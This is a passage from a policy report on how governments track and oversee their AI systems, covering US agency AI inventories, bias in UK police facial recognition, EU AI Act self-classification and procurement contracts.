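The broadest check is the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which examined AI inventories from 20 civilian agencies. The inventories listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five agencies gave full information on every use, while the other 15 had gaps or errors, such as not stating whether a use was still in development. Two listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found the same mistake in one of Homeland Security's two cybersecurity entries. The department acknowledged that it did not check whether the uses it listed were AI.

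Omissions from a list are harder to find than errors in it, and they usually come to light only when someone obtains a second list. Three campaign groups obtained a second list of ICE's AI tools by suing under freedom-of-information law. According to *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026), the records show that ICE had roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. Some of the unlisted tools may have been too new for an annual list, and a single entry might cover more than one tool. The Department of Homeland Security can also withhold tools it considers sensitive.

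Homeland Security's headquarters knew about at least some of the AI uses that the public and outside overseers could not see. The department's inspector general found 66 uses on the internal inventory that the department had left off the public one without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

The gap can close. Mackler reports that the same lawsuit revealed 62 active AI systems at Customs and Border Protection, whose public page now lists about 60. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 inventory had 158 active uses, up from 67 in the 2023 inventory.

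An annual list also goes out of date quickly. In August 2026 the FBI's chief AI officer told a conference that the bureau had 139 approved uses, although its January inventory listed 50. Much of the difference may be growth, since a spokesperson told FedScoop that further approvals would appear in the next annual inventory (*FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*, 2026). More worryingly, the January list showed that the FBI had not completed any of the risk requirements for its nine deployed high-impact uses. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, missed the April deadline and had still not posted an update in August.

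The Small Business Administration, which lends to and advises small companies, published no inventory of its AI uses until March 2026. According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (2026), officials believed from 2021 to 2023 that they had nothing to report. They had asked only within the information technology office, and so missed a machine-learning tool that the agency had adopted in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. By 2024 they had an internal list of 21 uses, and the agency promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but it did not. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether they had sent the list to OMB, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left.

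This is an almost pure case of structural secrecy, because the agency lost track of its AI and then of why it had lost track, and nothing in GAO's account suggests that anyone gained by it. The next omission is harder to classify. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency's inspector general found that the new inventory left out a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a process for collecting AI uses from every office.

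### Homeland Security's July 2026 revision

Homeland Security posted a revised AI inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline for the safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version.

| Use of AI | Change | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile identity checks for travellers (Customs and Border Protection) | No longer high-impact | No reason given; the agency erased answers about safeguards that it had already filled in |
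| Visa records search with face matching | No longer high-impact | The department explained that the tool was an advanced search and not a principal basis for any decision |
| Licence plate reader (ICE) | From full use back to pilot | No reason given; ICE deleted the answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress" |
| Live translation (ICE) | From development to full use | The new entry gives a start date of June 2025 |
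| Answer Engine, a screening tool (Transportation Security Administration) | Now high-impact | The department added information on safeguards but called an appeal process "not applicable" |
| AskTSA, an assistant for customer-service staff | Entry deleted | No reason given; the tool had been in use since December 2024 |

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told FedScoop that the travellers' entry was perhaps the most troubling, because the agency had done the work and then deleted the evidence. He praised the upgrade of Answer Engine but objected to the lack of an appeal process. He thought the translation entry was a good disclosure, since it listed the supplier, the risks and the precautions. However, ICE had been using the tool in immigration interviews for a year before that use appeared in the public inventory.

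The travellers' answers may have disappeared without anyone intending to hide them. The form requires these answers only while a use is labelled high-impact, so an official who changes the label has no reason to keep them. The agency would also have little reason to hide them, since completed safeguards would reflect well on it. OMB could prevent such losses by requiring agencies to leave old answers in place, with a date.

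The plate reader looks more suspicious. ICE had not finished the safeguards in January, faced a deadline in April, and by July had reclassified the tool as an exempt pilot. Such a pilot must be limited in scale and duration, which is hard to reconcile with a tool that had been in full use since September 2025. ICE may have scaled it back. OMB could check by asking for the chief AI officer's certificate, which every exempt pilot must have, and for the number of cameras and searches before and after the change.

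The department also retired ICE's Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated people awaiting immigration decisions from one to five on how likely they seemed to abscond. Mackler describes a circular effect in which closer monitoring raised a person's score and a higher score could justify closer monitoring. An outside expert whom FedScoop consulted could only guess that the tool had not helped ICE as intended, because the public inventory still contained too little information to say more after seven years of use.

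### When the form is complete

According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February 2026 that Homeland Security's January AI inventory contained the required information. The finding did not establish whether the tools worked. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the department and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

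A completed form can reveal little about an AI system. One example is the entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. By January, ICE had been using the app for eight months without a finished impact assessment, a monitoring system or a way to appeal, FedScoop reported. The revised entry states that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". According to EconoTimes, it gives no results or error rate. The entry also states that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection operates.

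The form is part of the problem because it has fields for only two of the five facts an overseer needs: that the system exists and what the agency uses it for. It also has fields for whether the agency has tested and monitored the system, but none for the threshold, the measured error rates or the number of people harmed. Even if Homeland Security answered every question truthfully, OMB could not tell from the answers how often Mobile Fortify identifies the wrong person.

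### Registers in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain publishes a narrower list than the United States. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The government made this compulsory for departments in 2024, but in January 2025 the register held only 33 records, a number that the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised that March. If a department considers a tool out of scope, the register has no entry for it. The American inventory should still list such a tool, without the high-impact label, so outsiders could count the 46 uses that Homeland Security had ruled out of that category.

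The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending, asked organisations directly about their AI systems rather than relying on the Dutch algorithm register. In 2024, 70 central government bodies reported 433 systems, of which only about 5% were in the public register. Registration was not yet a legal duty, and the Court still depended on what the organisations told it. These British and Dutch figures are about two years old, and both registers have probably grown since.

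### Are inventories worth the paperwork?

An official might object that inventories take staff away from useful work, and that agencies learn to fill in forms well instead of controlling their AI. OMB concedes some of this in its guidance, which lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, such as transcribing meetings and drafting documents, because listing every instance would be impracticable.

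Compiling the list probably takes a modest amount of staff time. If each of the 3,600 entries took 20 hours, which is a guess, the total would be 72,000 hours, or about 40 people working for a year across 41 agencies. Testing and monitoring take far more time, but an agency that uses AI to decide who gets a loan ought to do both whether or not it keeps a list.

The complaint about form-filling is stronger, because ICE's answer about monitoring would be equally acceptable on the form whether the monitoring was excellent or worthless. Entries can also make a system seem worse than it is. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) points out that readers of the 2025 inventory could easily jump to severe conclusions, and that some alarming entries describe old practices, such as using statistics to assign prisoners to security levels.

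But these are reasons to ask better questions and check the answers. OMB could ask for the latest error rate, the date of the test, and the number of appeals and how many succeeded, instead of asking whether there is monitoring. An agency that had measured nothing would have to leave a blank, which is easier to notice than a vague yes. The lists also make checking easier. Bowman could see that the plate reader's safeguards had disappeared only because he had the January version, and the Small Business Administration's inspector general could identify a missing pilot because there was finally an inventory to check.

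Auditors could look for omissions directly by drawing, say, 50 software contracts at random from an agency's purchasing records and checking whether the inventory lists the AI in them. If they found 20 AI features and only 11 were listed, they could estimate the inventory's coverage at roughly 55% without asking every office to write more. The method would miss free tools and software that staff built themselves, and it would work only where the contract or the supplier disclosed that the product contained AI.

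## What does a national authority stop knowing when responsibility is passed down?

Under devolved responsibility, a central authority leaves decisions about a system to local bodies or to the company that provides it. Police use of live facial recognition in England and Wales is an example. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, makes national policy and has paid for camera vans, but each of the 43 police forces decides whether to scan high streets for wanted people and what settings to use. The forces have no duty similar to that of American agencies, which must send a central office a list of their AI every year.

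A ministry that leaves decisions to others may stop collecting facts about them, as the Home Office largely did with live facial recognition. The Home Office and the police chiefs also knew for more than a year that their shared national search tool was biased before anyone told the data protection regulator. That was the worst gap in knowledge in this case, and passing down responsibility can't explain it.

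### How a face search works

Facial recognition software converts a face into a numerical template and scores its similarity to other faces. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes the main police uses. In a live search, cameras in a public place compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert nearby officers to possible matches. Thirteen forces did this in March 2026. In a retrospective search, police try to identify a suspect from a picture they already have, perhaps from a shop camera or a doorbell. They can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database, which every force shares. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's software.

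The match threshold is the lowest similarity score that counts as a possible match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the police are looking for. Each algorithm has its own scale, so 0.6 on one product may be stricter than 0.8 on another.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off for the national database's algorithm, made by Cognitec. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches, the collection included the volunteer's own photograph, which the software should have found. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match was false.

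| Threshold | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False match, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| False match, white people | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| False match, Asian people | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| False match, Black people | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| False match, white women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
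| False match, Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

The claim in press reports that the software is about 100 times worse for Black women than for white women refers to the 0.8 setting. The exact ratio is uncertain because the test included only 60 Black women and the rate for white women probably comes from a single false match. The gap between white people and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance. At 0.9 the gap disappears because the software falsely matches nobody, but it then misses 8% of all the people it should find and 13% of the Black people it should find.

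A false facial recognition match harms someone in the database, not the person on camera. A woman whose old custody photograph is in the database can become a suspect because a stranger filmed in a shop looks like her.

### Who decides and who oversees

Chief constables decide how their forces use facial recognition. The National Police Chiefs' Council coordinates them, and the College of Policing issues guidance. No statute deals specifically with the technology, but the 2020 Bridges judgment requires each force to look into whether its software is biased.

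Many bodies share oversight. The Home Office sets policy and also bought the algorithm for the national database, so it partly oversees its own purchase. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and audits forces. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner advises on standards and visits forces. An inspectorate, HMICFRS, examines how well forces work, including how they record crime. Elected police and crime commissioners, or mayors in some areas, hold each chief constable to account locally. The Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework* calls the arrangement a "patchwork" and lists other bodies, including the Forensic Science Regulator.

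### What the Home Office did not count

Sarah Jones, the policing minister, described gaps in the Home Office's knowledge of facial recognition in three written answers to Parliament. In *Police* (Jones, 2025), she said the Home Office held no data on arrests made through facial recognition, because decisions about live deployments "rest with individual police forces". In *Police* (Jones, 2026), she said forces did not have to tell the department when they used live cameras. In *Biometrics* (Jones, 2026), she said the department did not know how many people the cameras had scanned. She referred the MPs to the forces' websites.

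The Home Office did not record the settings either, a source in the department told PoliticsHome for the article *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition*. The source again pointed to the websites. Most police forces used one algorithm at a setting of 0.64, which the National Physical Laboratory had tested. Essex and Suffolk used a different algorithm at 0.55, and Suffolk's policy allowed officers to go lower in an emergency, such as the aftermath of a terrorist attack.

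The Home Office could have found out most of this easily. POST reports that live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales in 2024, so someone had already added up the forces' figures. Only 13 forces were using live cameras, and the Home Office could have asked each of them for its numbers. Jones's reason explains who makes the decisions, but not why the department can't count the results, particularly those from the ten vans it had paid for. She did say that the department was funding a national evaluation. By November 2026 the Home Office could also cite 173 arrests from a camera pilot in Croydon, in south London, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). But that figure came from one force and was chosen to promote the technology, so it can't replace regular collection.

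For retrospective searches, by contrast, the Home Office had more accurate information than some police forces. In 2023 Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, reported that 13 of the UK's 45 territorial forces had denied using retrospective facial recognition in 2022, although Home Office figures showed that they had made thousands of searches between them. Humberside Police said that it had mistakenly answered about live cameras, and that it relied on another force to run its searches. The Home Office had the right figures because the searches went through a national system, but it lacked equivalent figures for live cameras, which forces operate themselves.

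Even the national system counted only searches. When Wilding and Milmo asked London's Metropolitan Police how many arrests had resulted from retrospective matches, the force said the data was not available.

### How the finding of bias travelled

The Home Office had some warning long before 2024. It upgraded the database's algorithm in 2021, and its own tests the next year found many more correct matches. The tests also found more false matches for women than for men, with differences between racial groups. Wilding and Boffey reported this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a December 2025 investigation that drew on internal police documents.

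The department decided in the winter of 2023 to commission the National Physical Laboratory's tests. In *Biometrics*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, gave Parliament the dates of the later events. The contracts dated from March 2024, and the department received early findings between then and October. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for pictures of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under.

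The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by ordering a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, as the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its decision a month after making it. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication that October.

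In spring 2025 another overseer, the inspectorate, told forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. If the inspectors had not heard about the tests, they were recommending more use of a tool without knowing its main defect.

The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025. The next day the ICO said, in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), that it had learned of the bias only "last week" and was disappointed, given its "regular engagement" with the department and the police. Hanson later told Parliament that the department had briefed the ICO "ahead of" publication. Both statements are true, but few readers would guess from Hanson's that the notice was so short. The association of police and crime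 commissioners also complained, in APCC (2025), that people had known of the failures "for some time" without telling the communities affected or "leading sector stakeholders".

The ICO was unaware of test results that a national body already had. That body had commissioned the tests on a national database, using an algorithm it had bought. Making 43 forces report their settings would not have revealed the results to the ICO, which needed the Home Office to forward a document. Nothing published so far shows whether anyone decided to withhold it. Officials may have thought of it as a matter between the department and the police, which would be structural secrecy. The police chiefs knew about the bias and chose to accept it, so ignorance does not explain their decision.

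Some facts in the same story really were missing, including how many of the matches lost after the change would have led police to the right person, which mattered a great deal to that decision. At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000, a loss of 10,500. In the laboratory's test, even the strictest setting lost only about 8% of correct matches. If police pictures were as good as the volunteers' photographs, nearly all of the lost matches would have been false, and the forces were complaining about losing useless leads. But pictures from shop cameras are often blurred, which lowers the score even for the right person, so the forces may have lost many real suspects. The published figures are not enough to tell which happened.

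Somebody could settle whether most possible matches are right by following a few hundred searches through to their outcomes. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* did roughly that for Police Scotland, and found evidence of a positive match in 81 of 4,006 searches, or 2%. The Scottish total includes searches of a separate database of child abuse images, so the figure can't be applied directly to England. But the review shows that the counting is feasible, and its result gives little reason to think that most possible matches are right.

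The police plainly know the current threshold, but the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to give it to Wilding and Boffey. The Home Office's summary states that the software finds the right person in "over 99%" of searches at the setting police use, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower in the laboratory's results. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, says the inspectorate counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned a possible match. If the 74% is comparable with the earlier 56%, the setting is probably no stricter than it was before the tests.

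If police use a setting of 0.75, the relevant error rate for Black women in the test is 38.5%, not 9.9%. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test collection, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. So none of the published rates is an estimate of how often police searches go wrong.

### Is local accountability enough?

There are arguments for the existing arrangement. British policing is local partly so that ministers cannot direct whom the police arrest, and a ministry that collects every setting may soon want to choose them. Forces also publish a good deal about live cameras. POST reports that the Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were wrong. That is an impressive result among millions of faces, and the force gives more detail than any American inventory entry for Mobile Fortify.

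Local checking has sometimes worked too. Essex had reported one false match when PoliticsHome wrote about it. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Essex later identified possible problems with accuracy and bias and paused its live cameras before the ICO's auditors arrived.

But Essex's pause also shows why a central authority is useful. Suffolk had been using the algorithm at the same setting, and a ministry with no record of settings could not have known which forces to warn. A single force may also have too few false alerts to reveal a pattern. Suppose 13 forces each have five false alerts a year. Four out of five involving Black people might be chance in any one force, but 50 out of 65 across the country would be alarming. A member of the public would have to check 13 websites to find that pattern, and could do so only if all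 the forces recorded ethnicity in the same way.

Local accountability didn't help with the national database either. The websites cover live deployments, but the bias was in the retrospective tool, and the elected commissioners who are supposed to hold chief constables to account were among those not told about it. The commissioners concluded that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

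The remaining defence is human review. The Home Office points out that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check every retrospective match, and look for other evidence before acting. Review must be stopping many false matches, or a tool used 25,000 times a month would have produced far more known cases of serious harm. But the National Physical Laboratory did not test the review process. Review is also probably hard, because the software picks the most similar faces out of 19 million, so a false match will tend to look like the suspect to a person too.

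A police inspectorate report published in November 2026 found that some investigators did not know a facial recognition match was only a lead, and some did not make enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports these findings, summarising the Guardian's coverage. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO's own audits found compliance with data protection law "inconsistent overall", with weaknesses in senior oversight and record-keeping.

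So the defence is partly true, but nobody has measured how far it holds. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the national database. That is weak evidence, because a force has to recognise its mistake and then choose to report it. A few months later, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter from the Joint Committee on Human Rights to the home secretary, mentioned allegations that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after false matches. One of the alleged arrests took place after the laboratory's report came out. The committee asked how the Home Office kept track of such arrests and how many there had been.

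### The planned regulator and the new algorithm

The government has accepted that the arrangement needs changing, and Jones herself called oversight "fragmented". According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, the King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's legislative programme, promised a Police Reform Bill with a "single, expert regulatory body" for facial recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (4 November 2026) says that the new body will take over and expand the work of existing overseers, and will have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government also promises independent bias testing and a statutory code of practice.

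The bill had still not reached Parliament on 17 November, when William Webster, the current biometrics commissioner, responded. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plan but asked which powers the legislation itself would contain, who would judge whether a use was acceptable, and whether the regulator would have enough money and expertise. He had also seen forces run live cameras in different ways. Sampson, a former commissioner, had objected in *Why the latest consultation on UK police biometrics watchdog leaves too many questions* that the proposed body would oversee only some uses of some biometrics. The government has since extended the framework to other public bodies, which partly answers his objection.

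The ICO could not have sought an injunction against a police force in 2024 over a bias it hadn't heard of. A more modest rule would have helped, requiring anyone who tests a police algorithm to send the results to the regulator within, say, 30 days. Webster made a similar point to Wilding and Boffey in December 2025, when he urged the Home Office to consider how it keeps regulators informed of research and known risks. Getting the missing counts would take a separate rule requiring forces to report settings, false matches and wrongful arrests in a common format. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* also describes the Home Office's plan for a national registry of police AI, which would record how forces had checked that each tool was reliable.

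The replacement algorithm is late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to start operational tests early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it should be in operation that year. The department now says that forces can start using it "from next year", meaning 2027. Unless the pilots have gone much further than that wording suggests, most searches still use the old algorithm, which police chiefs have known to be biased since September 2024.

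The threshold will still matter with the new software, made by Idemia. Hanson told Parliament that the software "can be used" without statistically significant bias, but whether it is depends on the setting. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police would have to keep to the settings without such bias. It had good reason to ask, because in 2024 police forces got a safer setting reversed within a month.

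### When the provider decides

The European Union's AI Act, which does not bind British police, passes one important decision down to the provider, usually the company that develops and markets a system. An annex to the Act lists sensitive uses, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, screening job applicants and assessing who is entitled to public benefits. Systems for these uses normally count as high-risk, and their providers must manage risks, keep technical records, meet accuracy standards and allow for human oversight.

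Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though the use is on the list. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
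- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or reliability.

No authority has to approve the provider's conclusion. The provider must write down its assessment before selling the system, give it to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. In the entry, the provider names the condition it relies on and briefly gives its reasons. The American inventory form requires less of an agency that removes its own high-impact label. For policing, migration and border control, the entry goes into a section that the public can't see. An authority that suspects a wrong classification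 can investigate, order the provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the rules.

The supplier of the hypothetical benefits agency's fraud tool might describe its score as preparatory work, but that would probably fail, because scoring claimants from their records looks like profiling. It might do better to argue that the tool is not on the list at all, because looking for fraud is different from assessing entitlement. It would then have no assessment to write and nothing to register. Authorities can use the database to find providers that claim an exemption, but not those that think they don't need one.

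In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempted systems, as part of a package to reduce paperwork. Providers would still have had to write the assessment and produce it on request. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 that the change would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption too freely. They were right at least about accountability, since an authority can't request the assessment of a system it doesn't know exists. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept the registration duty in the amendments they agreed in May 2026.

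The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until providers have to classify their systems under those rules, nobody can say how many will decide theirs are exempt, or how often an authority will ask for their reasons.

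## What do supplier contracts keep from the overseer?

A public body can make disclosure of facts about an AI system a condition of buying it, without waiting for the AI Act or any other statute. It has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. In practice, public bodies often sign without asking for this information, and their staff sometimes use systems for which no one has signed a contract.

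### How a purchase loses information

The contract for the hypothetical benefits agency's fraud-scoring tool may treat the design and test results as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because rivals lack it, so the agency never receives them. Or the agency may receive them under a non-disclosure agreement. An analyst could then know that the tool flags 16% of honest claimants who have moved home, but not be free to tell the ombudsman. A regulator with legal powers can usually override such an agreement, but only if it knows what information to demand.

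The supplier may run the tool on its own servers and own the logs. The agency then sees a score, but only the supplier has a record of which version and settings produced it. The contract may give the agency no right to test the tool. The supplier may also have bought the scoring model from another company, which has no contract with the agency and no duty to answer its questions.

Agency staff can also use an AI system without a contract. An investigator can open a free trial account, which leaves no tender or invoice for an auditor to find. Or they can use a system that belongs to another public body, so it never appears among their own agency's purchases.

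### Searches that nobody counted

GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen had conducted criminal investigations using facial recognition systems that belonged to companies or to state and local bodies. Only ICE had a way to track which of these systems its staff used, and it was still putting that in place in November 2020.

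Officials at one agency told GAO that their staff did not use outside systems. They then polled the staff and learned that they had used such systems for more than 1,000 searches. Another agency polled its field offices, but people there answered from memory, and the agency could not promise that the answers were complete.

Ten agencies had used a company's service on a free trial. The Postal Inspection Service's trial lasted about ten months. The Park Police once asked a state agency to help identify a dead person found in a park, and the state agency ran the search on its own free trial, so no federal purchasing record would have shown it.

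The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) said they did not track outside systems because they did not own them. The Postal Inspection Service said the owners were responsible for governing the systems' use. But the owner of a driving-licence database can hardly know what a postal inspector does with a match. The agencies do not seem to have stayed ignorant on purpose. The agency with the 1,000 searches first gave a wrong answer but gave a better one when pressed, and seven of the 13 agencies without tracking either called it feasible or raised no particular concern.

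GAO recommended that each of the 13 start tracking these systems and then assess their risks. GAO's follow-up gives the position in March 2026.

| Agency | Tracking in place by | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Postal Inspection Service | October 2021 | Done by March 2023 |
| Food and Drug Administration (criminal investigators) | December 2021 | Done by October 2022 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | January 2022 | Dropped: stopped using outside systems |
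| Secret Service | March 2022 | Done by September 2024 |
| Customs and Border Protection | June 2022 | Done by November 2024 |
| FBI | August 2022 | Done by June 2025 |
| Marshals Service | October 2022 | Done |
| IRS (criminal investigators) | December 2022 | Dropped: no use since tracking began |
| Park Police | June 2023 | Dropped: no plans to use outside systems |
| Capitol Police | June 2023 | Dropped: stopped using outside systems |
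| Bureau of Diplomatic Security | August 2025 | Not done |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | Partly addressed | Not done |
| Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | Partly addressed | Not done |

Eight agencies had tracking in place within 18 months of the report, while the Bureau of Diplomatic Security took more than four years. ATF and DEA, both part of the Justice Department, told GAO that the department had put its final policy on facial recognition on hold and that they would act once it gave them direction. This is a weak excuse, because the department's interim policy of December 2023 already requires them to track these systems, and the FBI and the Marshals Service, also part of the department, had tracking in place in 2022 without any such policy. Tracking also takes little work. Postal inspectors enter the name of the system, the date, their own name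 and the case number.

The agencies that reported no further use are harder to judge. Investigators may have lost interest once they had to ask permission, which would suggest that the searches had not been very valuable, or some may still search without recording it. An auditor could check by asking the companies which accounts use the agency's email addresses. The FBI's method may also miss some use, because it requires staff to coordinate "procurement" with one branch, and an agent with a free trial may not think of it as procurement.

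### The Bridges judgment

GAO can only recommend that an agency find something out, but a court in Britain can rule that failing to find out was unlawful, as the Court of Appeal did in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's live facial recognition, which it had used about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. The technology company NEC supplied the software, NeoFace Watch.

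Part of his case rested on the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges complained that the police had not found out whether the software was biased, though he did not allege that it was.

The police relied partly on a review by one of their officers of 290 alerts, 208 of which were false. White people accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones, so he saw no sign of racial bias. But the system immediately deletes every face that does not produce an alert, so nobody knew how many people from each group had walked past. The other 1.5% is about three false alerts, which would be a high rate if 300 people from ethnic minorities had passed the cameras and a low one if 30,000 had. The court accepted that the police could not have those numbers, because deleting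 the faces protects privacy, but said that the software might still be biased and that this needed testing.

The officer also saw no bias between the sexes, although 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men. Many of the women's false alerts involved two people on the watchlist who resembled many others. That might explain the difference, but confirming it would require a proper test.

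The police also had a statement from a manager at the supplier, who said that the make-up, scale and sources of the software's training data were commercially sensitive. He would say only that the data included roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. The police obtained this statement only because Bridges sued. Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, replied that such assurances could not rule out bias, and that he could not assess the software without access to the data.

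The court thought the supplier's secrecy "may be understandable", but held that it did not release the police from their duty. The duty is "non-delegable", so a public body cannot meet it by taking a supplier's word. The police had never tried to verify, directly or through an independent check, that the software had no unacceptable racial or sexual bias. The court also rejected the argument that an officer's review of each match was enough, partly because people misidentify faces too.

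This is a duty to inquire, so a public body that lacks relevant information has to acquire it. The police breached the duty by failing to ask, whatever they suspected. The lower court had excused them because there was no firm evidence of bias, which the Court of Appeal said put "the cart before the horse". *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) describes the issue as whether the government or the person affected should bear the burden of testing a government algorithm, and the judgment puts the first burden on the government.

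The duty, however, requires only reasonable steps and "does not require the impossible". It governs how a public body decides, so a force that tested its software, found a bias and considered it seriously could meet the duty and keep using the software, though it might then break the separate ban on discrimination. The duty does not bind the supplier, and NEC did not have to disclose anything. The duty also does not require a force to send its test results to a regulator. Bridges won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but that required someone to know about the cameras and bring a case.

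The equality duty also covers only protected characteristics. A British version of the benefits agency would have to ask whether its tool treated women or disabled people worse. It would have to ask the same about people who had moved home only if they came disproportionately from a protected group.

The argument in court centred on the training data, but a tester can measure error rates without it, as the National Physical Laboratory's later tests of police software showed. For a buyer who wants to know the error rates, permission to test the software is more useful than a list of the supplier's image sources.

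### What buyers forget to ask for

The evidence suggests that missing clauses do at least as much damage as secrecy clauses, which get most of the attention. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 records requests in 23 American states about six predictive programs used by state and local government. In almost every case, they could not obtain enough information to judge the program. Suppliers' broad claims of trade secrecy were one obstacle, but a bigger one was that governments had often failed to create useful records of what a program was for and how well it worked, or to get enough information from the supplier. The study is eight years old and covers simpler software than agencies buy today.

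Homeland Security's AI inventory suggests that the problem persisted. *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025), from the Washington think tank New America, found that the department had developed only 5% of the uses in its 2024 inventory entirely in-house. The department reported performance measures for only 16% of the uses that involved contractors. Only 19% of all uses had complete or widely available documentation of things like training and test data.

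The department may have left an entry blank because the supplier withheld the figures, because it never asked for them, or because it had them and didn't enter them. It left questions about harmful effects, group differences and appeals unanswered in 90% of cases, so some of the blanks probably reflect careless form-filling. New America points out that the department might be able to request information case by case, but by then it may already be using the system.

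GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) shows more directly what goes wrong. It examines 13 AI purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and other agreements. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so the findings don't show how common each problem is.

Two of the AI systems were at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). One assessed damage to buildings from aerial photographs after disasters. FEMA had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract, so it could not share the results with state and federal partners. The other system helped communities write plans for reducing disaster risks. FEMA bought it through an existing contract to save time. This limited the terms FEMA could add, so it could not require the supplier to test the system after the award.

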